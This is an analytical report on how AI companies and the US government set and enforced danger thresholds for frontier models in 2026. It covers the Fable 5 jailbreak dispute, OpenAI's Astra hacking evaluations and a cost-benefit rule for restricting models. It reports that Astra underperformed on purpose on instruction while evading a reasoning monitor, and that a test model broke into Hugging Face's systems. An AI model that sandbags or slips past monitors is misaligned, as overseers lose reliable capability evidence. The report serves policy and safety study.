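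Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. This suggests the model helped a lot with written plans, but it is much weaker evidence about laboratory work, where the later trial of novices found no clear benefit.

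Anthropic's framework at the time required the company to treat a model as above the threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. So Anthropic added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightened its security to make the model harder to steal. It judged that the next level of protection was unnecessary.

The protections were narrow, and Anthropic expected most users never to notice them. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic used some engineering work and computing power unnecessarily, and the protections blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. The zero-ash rule also favoured caution when there was doubt, but the only response it allowed was closing the airspace.

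Critics objected to how Anthropic met its own standard. About a week before the release, it had changed the framework so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing a model. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said this weakened the requirement just as it was about to apply.

The doubt has also lasted much longer than "provisional" suggests. Anthropic still applied the precaution to Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It wrote in the Opus 4.7 system card that the lower threshold was so loosely specified that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes it. More testing can't settle that kind of doubt, because someone has to decide what "significantly help" means.

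OpenAI has taken the same approach to biology since 2025. It treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, and did the same with Astra, which passed three of the four tests for that level. One of the three was a multiple-choice test with a pass mark of 80%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but passed with 90% because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals this way is a reasonable precaution against missing a danger, but training a model to refuse more can then make it look more capable. OpenAI says that two of the tests Astra passed may now be too easy to be useful, and that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

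### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company had come to this view the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests.

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI took milder steps instead. It introduced stricter security for its most capable models, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused the Astra activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown required by the framework.

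OpenAI could argue in two ways that it met the requirement. The first is that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "Critical", although its own governance framework gives treating the two alike as an example of a safety margin. The second is that the new security requirements were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. That is plausible, but outsiders had no published standard to check it against. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

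OpenAI had another reason to slow down. During a security test, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the early evidence about Astra together made work on its safeguards more urgent. So the delay can't be attributed to the threshold alone. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

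By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. The most telling evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

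Correcting the browser test removed one of the usual reasons to doubt a success in a simplified environment, but the result still doesn't clearly meet the definition of Critical. A model can qualify by developing attacks that exploit flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail. Irregular's tests added successes against other products, but none against a fully hardened target. A model can also qualify by devising new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carrying them out from start to finish. This is closer to what Astra did in the laboratory, but the definition doesn't specify how hardened a target must be or how many successes are enough.

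OpenAI's discussion of the hacking tests mentions no pass mark for the Critical level, so the decision rested on judgement. OpenAI decided against its own commercial interest, since a lower rating would have required less of the company. AISI's later results on Zero Energy suggest that the decision was right.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts. The public version refuses most requests for offensive hacking, and additional systems check conversations for misuse. Approved defenders can use a less restricted version through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack that proves a flaw is real, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The two versions give different access to the same capability, and the main barrier between them is OpenAI's vetting of customers.

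OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the safeguards as sufficient, and the company's leaders agreed. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the safeguards and reported none. In its own searches, OpenAI found some new ways to get help with attacks, and it says it then dealt with these weaknesses.

Astra can be tricked into helping with hacking. It refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to do this, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, and the monitoring systems might catch those that the model lets through. But the Critical level concerns attacks that could do enormous damage, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how likely one is with all the safeguards working, so nobody outside the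 company can say whether the risk has been sufficiently minimised.

Astra also made low test scores harder to trust. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra did this in its capability tests. But a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one, so the working attacks that put Astra in the Critical category for hacking are stronger evidence than the low scores that kept it out of that category for biology.

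## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government had learned of a report that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have the model find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. After Anthropic built a stronger filter, the government lifted the controls on 30 June. It has not published its evidence or said how dangerous a model must be to justify such an order.

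### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from what followed.

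The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

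Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter counted access by any foreign national as an export, even if the person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this interpretation novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), because the department had advised since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

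The government's response didn't match the reported fault very well. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in a filter, but the letter restricted users by nationality.

### The dispute over the baseline

Anthropic disputed the baseline, meaning what an attacker could do without the bypass, but didn't deny that the bypass worked. If the bypass only gets an attacker what a weaker public model would provide, it gives no uplift.

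On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could do this too. Anthropic names eight of these models, five of which are its own.

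Anthropic had also designed the filter to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, much as Eurocontrol drew a buffer around the densest ash. Anthropic says the bypass let through only requests in this margin. It had found no "universal" bypass, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic was losing business and preparing to sell shares to the public when it made these claims. But the claims are specific, and Amazon and the government had the report and could have checked them. Anthropic's argument is weaker when it moves from what the researchers obtained to what the technique could have obtained. If the researchers tried it only on easy flaws, weaker models would match their results even if the technique could have obtained much more. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but its detailed published results cover only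 the flaws in Amazon's report.

Public accounts of the report also differ. Mayer Brown, summarising press coverage, describes a bypass that gave access to Fable 5's full hacking abilities, including the ability to find previously unknown flaws. Anthropic describes flaws that were already known, which the model may have read about in training.

### The government's case

Officials defended the order largely by describing how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A White House official said "our hands were tied", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the bypass (Axios, 2026, *They screwed us*). All these people had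 a stake in how the dispute was portrayed, and most spoke anonymously. Even if Sacks is right, a company's attitude is poor evidence of how dangerous its model is.

A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying a report by Politico. But Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked. To answer Anthropic's objection, the NSA would also have had to try the weaker models, and it is unclear from the official's reported remarks whether it did.

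Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of ...", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter doesn't require it.

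Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass.

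This second motive would explain better than the first why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave Mythos 5's users little that they lacked. If officials were worried about who had Mythos 5, publishing the weaker models' results would have addressed only part of their concern.

### Justified, hasty or political?

Some critics of the government thought it might have been right to act. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could abuse such power, but accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis to the fear of foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for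 every foreigner in the world.

The claim that the government acted hastily has better support. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the government acted before the testing process it had ordered ten days earlier could have been set up. Axios, after speaking to unnamed sources, concluded that the government had hastily used a broad measure instead of a precise one.

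Others suspected a political motive, because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models, and that this fed speculation about a grudge. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks later the government also restricted an OpenAI model, which weakens the theory. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a letter threatening criminal penalties.

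### What ended it

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 approved American companies and government agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

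Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible. They settled for less, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the filter would block others.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others (all invented figures). It would block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users whose requests are wrongly blocked still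 get an answer.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the government could have hurt the company's plan to sell shares. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He didn't say which change had made the model acceptable, so it is hard to tell how much the filter and the promises each mattered.

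### From any bypass to graded severity

Anthropic argued that if any narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, companies could release almost nothing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale to separate minor bypasses from serious ones. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return uses four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
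| Capability gain | Existing tools do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public |

Assessors add up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the bypass 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

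The scale therefore assumes Anthropic's position in the June dispute. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the bypass produced no capability gain, so it would get the lowest rating. That may well be right, but a government that adopted the scale would be accepting the principle that a bypass with no capability gain deserves the lowest rating, as well as the method for calculating ratings.

Europe made a similar change in April 2010, when it replaced a ban on flying through any forecast ash with limits on ash concentration. In both cases, a rule against any trace of the hazard became unworkable once the hazard was common, and grading the hazard let people respond in proportion. Companies with a stake in the outcome also helped set both scales. For ash, the engine makers had to agree to the limit.

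But regulators adopted the ash limit as a rule, while the severity scale is still an industry proposal. The ash zones also determined where aircraft could fly. Anthropic says how it would respond to the worst bypasses, but its scale doesn't specify a level at which a government should withdraw a model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closer to doing so. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported bypass, test it on models from several companies and judge its severity on four criteria of their own. The government could then respond with measures ranging from a repair to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

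The ash analogy fails most seriously because Anthropic's scale uses a moving baseline. A bypass becomes less severe on that scale as other tools catch up, whereas an engine that can tolerate 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre doesn't become more tolerant because there is more ash over the next country. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That would have been a serious result in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but every scanner detects it today, so the capability gain is zero.

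This is reasonable for judging one bypass, since blocking what everybody already has protects nobody, but it is riskier for judging a series of models. Suppose each new model makes attackers 20% more effective than the last, and regulators object only to a jump of 50% (invented figures). No model would trigger a response, but after ten releases attackers would be about six times as effective (1.2^10). To notice this, regulators would also need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

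### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The government already had a plan for setting thresholds when it acted against Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

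Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the order. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Whoever is right, the company couldn't have followed the formal process, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it.

The same uncertainty applied to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first such request before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers individually. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

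In this case the public accounts mention no bypass. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the strongest version had not reached the company's Critical level for hacking. In tests on two browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The government was evidently using some threshold other than OpenAI's, or deciding without one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the second view, saying the administration itself didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

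The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covers. Participation is voluntary, but after June a developer would be unwise to ignore Kessler's statement to Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's path.

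### What an outsider can check

In April 2010, an airline that disagreed with the airspace closure could read the rule, check the forecast and send up an aircraft, even if the flight proved little. Outsiders in June 2026 could read Anthropic's account and the officials' replies, but they couldn't check them against the government's threshold or Amazon's report because they had neither.

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers. But they can publish a threshold without publishing the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules did this for decades. The limits on encryption strength and computer performance were public, while the assessment methods stayed classified. She wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will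 review their model. She also asks for a time limit on reviews, published criteria for choosing trusted partners, written reasons with a right of appeal, and public reports on how many models the government reviews and with what result.

AI abilities are harder to express as a number than encryption strength, so a published threshold would probably still leave room for argument. It would at least let outsiders see whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

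Outsiders can check part of the evidence on safeguards. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Anthropic now lets anyone report a bypass of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with the company. But De Mooy writes that, days after the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

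The central claim in the June dispute, that weaker models can find the flaws in Amazon's report without a bypass, as Anthropic says, would be fairly easy to test. An independent tester would need the list of flaws and access to those models, but not the bypass. Publishing the list would give attackers little if the flaws were already known, as Anthropic also says. Otherwise, Britain's AISI or another trusted tester could run the comparison in private and publish only the result.

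## When should a regulator restrict an AI model before any harm has been observed?

A regulator should restrict a model when the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss the restriction would cause. It doesn't have to wait for an attack or be sure the model is dangerous, but it has to estimate a probability that nobody can measure well. When the evidence is weak, the outcome often depends on who has to prove their case, and American lawmakers and AI companies spent much of late 2026 arguing about that.

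### A rule for deciding

The rule is to restrict if:

p × L × s > C

Here p is the probability that the hazard is dangerous, L is the loss if it is dangerous and nobody restricts it, s is the share of that loss the restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of the restriction.

Volcanic ash makes a convenient illustration, though the figures are too rough to judge the 2010 closure by. Suppose 28,000 flights a day would operate in Europe and closing the airspace costs $200 million a day, which was IATA's first estimate of the airlines' losses. Suppose also that each lost airliner costs $2.25 billion (say, 200 lives valued at $10 million each, plus $250 million for the aircraft and other damage). A closure prevents every crash, so s is 1. It breaks even when:

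28,000 × crash rate × $2.25 billion = $200 million

crash rate = about 3 per million flights

Closing the airspace is worth the cost if ash would bring down more than about three flights in a million. This break-even rate depends on which costs the regulator counts. Oxford Economics put the loss to world GDP at $4.7 billion in the first week, or about $670 million a day, which would raise the rate to about 11 per million.

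Test flights could not have ruled out a crash rate this low. By the rule of three, ruling out three crashes per million flights would take nearly a million flights without a crash, more than a month of normal European traffic. The 200,000 flights that IATA cited in May 2010 were far too few. A regulator therefore had to estimate the crash rate from what ash does to engines.

Ash can also damage aircraft without causing a crash. If each damaged aircraft costs $10 million to repair (an invented figure), a closure breaks even on repair bills alone when about 7 flights in 10,000 would otherwise suffer damage. But airlines pay those bills themselves, so a regulator could reasonably let them decide whether to take the risk.

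### When a short delay pays for itself

The rule treats p as fixed, but a regulator can often improve its estimate of p by waiting for a test. Suppose the weather will keep ash over Europe for a week, and the regulator would otherwise close the airspace for all seven days, at a cost of $1.4 billion. A research aircraft needs one day to measure the ash, and there is a 50% chance it will find too little to justify keeping the airspace closed. Closing for one day and then deciding costs $200 million plus, on average, half of the remaining $1.2 billion, for a total of $800 million. The measurement therefore saves an average of $600 million. Even if the chance of finding so little ash were only 10%, the average saving would be $120 million.

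On these figures, keeping a research aircraft ready in April 2010 would have been well worth it. But without an agreed tolerance limit, even a perfect ash reading on the first day would not have settled whether aircraft could fly.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test flags 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 31% chance of being dangerous (80 ÷ 260). The test passes 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so a model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous (20 ÷ 740).

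Weaker elicitation makes the test miss more dangerous models. If the testers write poor prompts or stop too early, they might catch only 40% of the dangerous models. They might also flag fewer safe models, since they elicit less capability from every model.

| Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
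| 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |

Compared with the better test, a model flagged by the test in the last row is just as likely to be dangerous, but a model that passes is more than twice as likely to be. So a pass gives a regulator the most reason to ask how hard the testers tried.

Now suppose a dangerous model would do $16 billion of damage in a year, and limiting access to it would prevent half of that and cost $1 billion. The break-even probability is 12.5% (1 ÷ 8). At 10%, with no test, the regulator would allow a full release. With the better test, it would limit access to flagged models, and the average gain per model is:

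(0.08 × $8 billion) − (0.26 × $1 billion) = $380 million

The model has an 8% chance of being both dangerous and flagged, in which case the restriction prevents $8 billion of damage. It has a 26% chance of being flagged, whether or not it is dangerous, and the restriction then costs $1 billion. Holding the model back for four weeks to run the test would cost about $77 million, so the delay is worthwhile. With the test in the second row, the gain is only $100 million, so the delay is barely worthwhile.

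A test is useful only if some result would change the decision. If the break-even probability were 5%, a pass on the better test would justify release, but a pass on either weaker test would not. The regulator would then restrict the model whatever the results of the weaker tests.

### Precaution or evidence first?

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting early. Governments adopted a moderate version in the Rio Declaration at a UN conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the decision rule, since p can be far below 1 and the "cost-effective" condition keeps C in the calculation. A stronger version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. ICAO's guidance to avoid all ash worked in much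 the same way.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions also create risks, which it would forbid too. The 2010 airspace closure temporarily put thousands of Kenyan farm workers out of work. Withholding a model that is good at finding software flaws leaves defenders unaware of flaws it could have found. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general. He wants development to slow down but thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty. He runs a company that sells AI, but the harms of restriction are real regardless of his interest.

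Supporters of an evidence-first policy would make companies test, disclose and report, but would restrict models only on good evidence of harm. They worry that early rules will target the wrong danger and then prove hard to remove. The zero-ash rule supports the second worry, since it lasted for decades without hard evidence. California's SB 53 is fairly close to this approach. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state.

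The usual argument for restricting a model before any harm has been observed is that the harm itself may be the first evidence of danger. Özcan notes that several dangerous industries got proper safety rules only after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Institutions also need time to respond once they have the evidence, and Amodei describes them as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

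Whether a regulator should restrict a model before seeing harm probably depends on whether small harms come before large ones. Criminals attack computer networks all the time, so analysts can watch AI's effect grow, and Britain's NCSC could report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within three months of the rise beginning. Regulators can therefore wait for evidence on much of cybercrime, though not on a sudden attack on a power grid. The case for precaution is much stronger for biological attacks, which are so rare that the first clear evidence of AI's help might be an epidemic.

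### Who has to prove what

Where companies must prove that they are safe, the standard can be very strict. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year, according to Özcan, and the French limit is ten times stricter. British operators must show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth. For aircraft, the US limit on the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

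OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts at an international summit disagreed about using numerical risk thresholds for AI. Some doubted that anyone could estimate the risks, because there have been few incidents and the systems have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The doubters seem right for now. In the example above, a model that passed a good test still had a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. That is far above one in 10,000, though it isn't the same kind of probability as a yearly accident rate. Requiring developers to prove safety to a nuclear standard would amount to a ban, unless the regulator also specified which tests would be enough.

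Putting the whole burden of proof on the government has the opposite fault. The developer has the model, the records and the engineers, so it can produce evidence far more cheaply than the government can. But it has little reason to run better tests unless inconclusive results prevent it from releasing the model.

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would divide the burden. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, with Representative Lori Trahan as its other main sponsor. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess whether they reduce risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If passed, the bill would put a test close to the decision rule into law.

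To stop a model in an emergency, the secretary of commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last for 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The secretary could therefore act on weak evidence for a short time, but would need better evidence to continue. This is a sensible way to use a delay to gather information. However, a developer could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

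A draft bill from Anthropic puts much more of the burden on the government. Politico published it in October 2026, after the company had circulated it among lawmakers. The table sets out the main differences, as described in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
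|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the risk must be | Imminent, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same |
| How much weight the government's view gets | A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | None, because the court decides every question afresh |
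| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, complains that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. In terms of the decision rule, the court must count C but need not count p × L × s. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the government would already have had to prove a risk of catastrophe. But a judge who followed the draft could agree that a catastrophe was a real possibility and still find that the order would do too much harm.

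Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself from a government that had recently targeted it, which is plausible after the events of June. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developers' control. Anthropic has promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

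Both texts require the risk to be imminent, which is hard to show with test results. A range score can show that a model can break into a company, but not that anyone is about to use it that way. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must already exist, but the attack need not have begun. A government lawyer could argue that releasing a very capable model creates such a risk at once, and a developer's lawyer would surely disagree. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes a related gap. Developers would have to report a model that escaped their control even if it did no harm, but the government could act only on very large risks.

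Other proposals would also make rules compulsory. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. That month, OpenAI asked Congress to require models to pass evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but expects the White House to be unenthusiastic.

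Federal review of AI models before release is currently voluntary. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the government should make it compulsory for hacking, where tests are most objective because testers can check whether a flaw exists and whether the model exploits it. The article also concedes that drug-style approval suits AI imperfectly, because a model's behavior depends on how people adapt it and what they connect it to. The argument about hacking is right for a single flaw but less convincing for a whole threshold, because AISI and Irregular tested the same model and reached different conclusions about hardened targets.

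### Choosing among milder and harsher responses

A regulator usually has several possible responses, and the best one depends on the probability of danger. The table uses the $16 billion loss from the earlier example and adds invented figures for two other responses.

| Response | Share of loss prevented | Cost | Best if the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Below 4% |
| Extra safeguards | 30% | $0.2 billion | 4% to 25% |
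| Limited access | 50% | $1 billion | 25% to 47% |
| Withdrawal | 90% | $4 billion | Above 47% |

A flagged model, with its 31% chance of danger, belongs in the third row. Limiting access to it would produce a net gain of $1.5 billion. Withdrawing it would also pass the simple rule, but the net gain would be only $0.4 billion, because it would prevent $4.4 billion of expected damage at a cost of $4 billion. So a harsh response has to be better than both doing nothing and the next mildest response.

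Restrictions on real models vary greatly in how much useful work they disrupt. Extra filters disrupt relatively little if they block few legitimate requests. Limiting a hacking model to vetted defenders keeps much of its benefit, because defenders gain the most from it, but this does little good if the vetting is poor. Withdrawing a general-purpose model disrupts the most, because users lose it for everything, including work unrelated to the danger. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for all purposes because of a reported weakness in one filter.

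Unlike the other responses, delay is valuable mostly for what people do in the meantime. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed some of its own training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks. He adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

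These waits are meant to slow down AI that builds better AI, but they can also be compared with the time danger tests take. Two weeks is long enough for many runs on a cyber range, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory took eight weeks, not counting analysis, so sixty days would just about cover the laboratory work.

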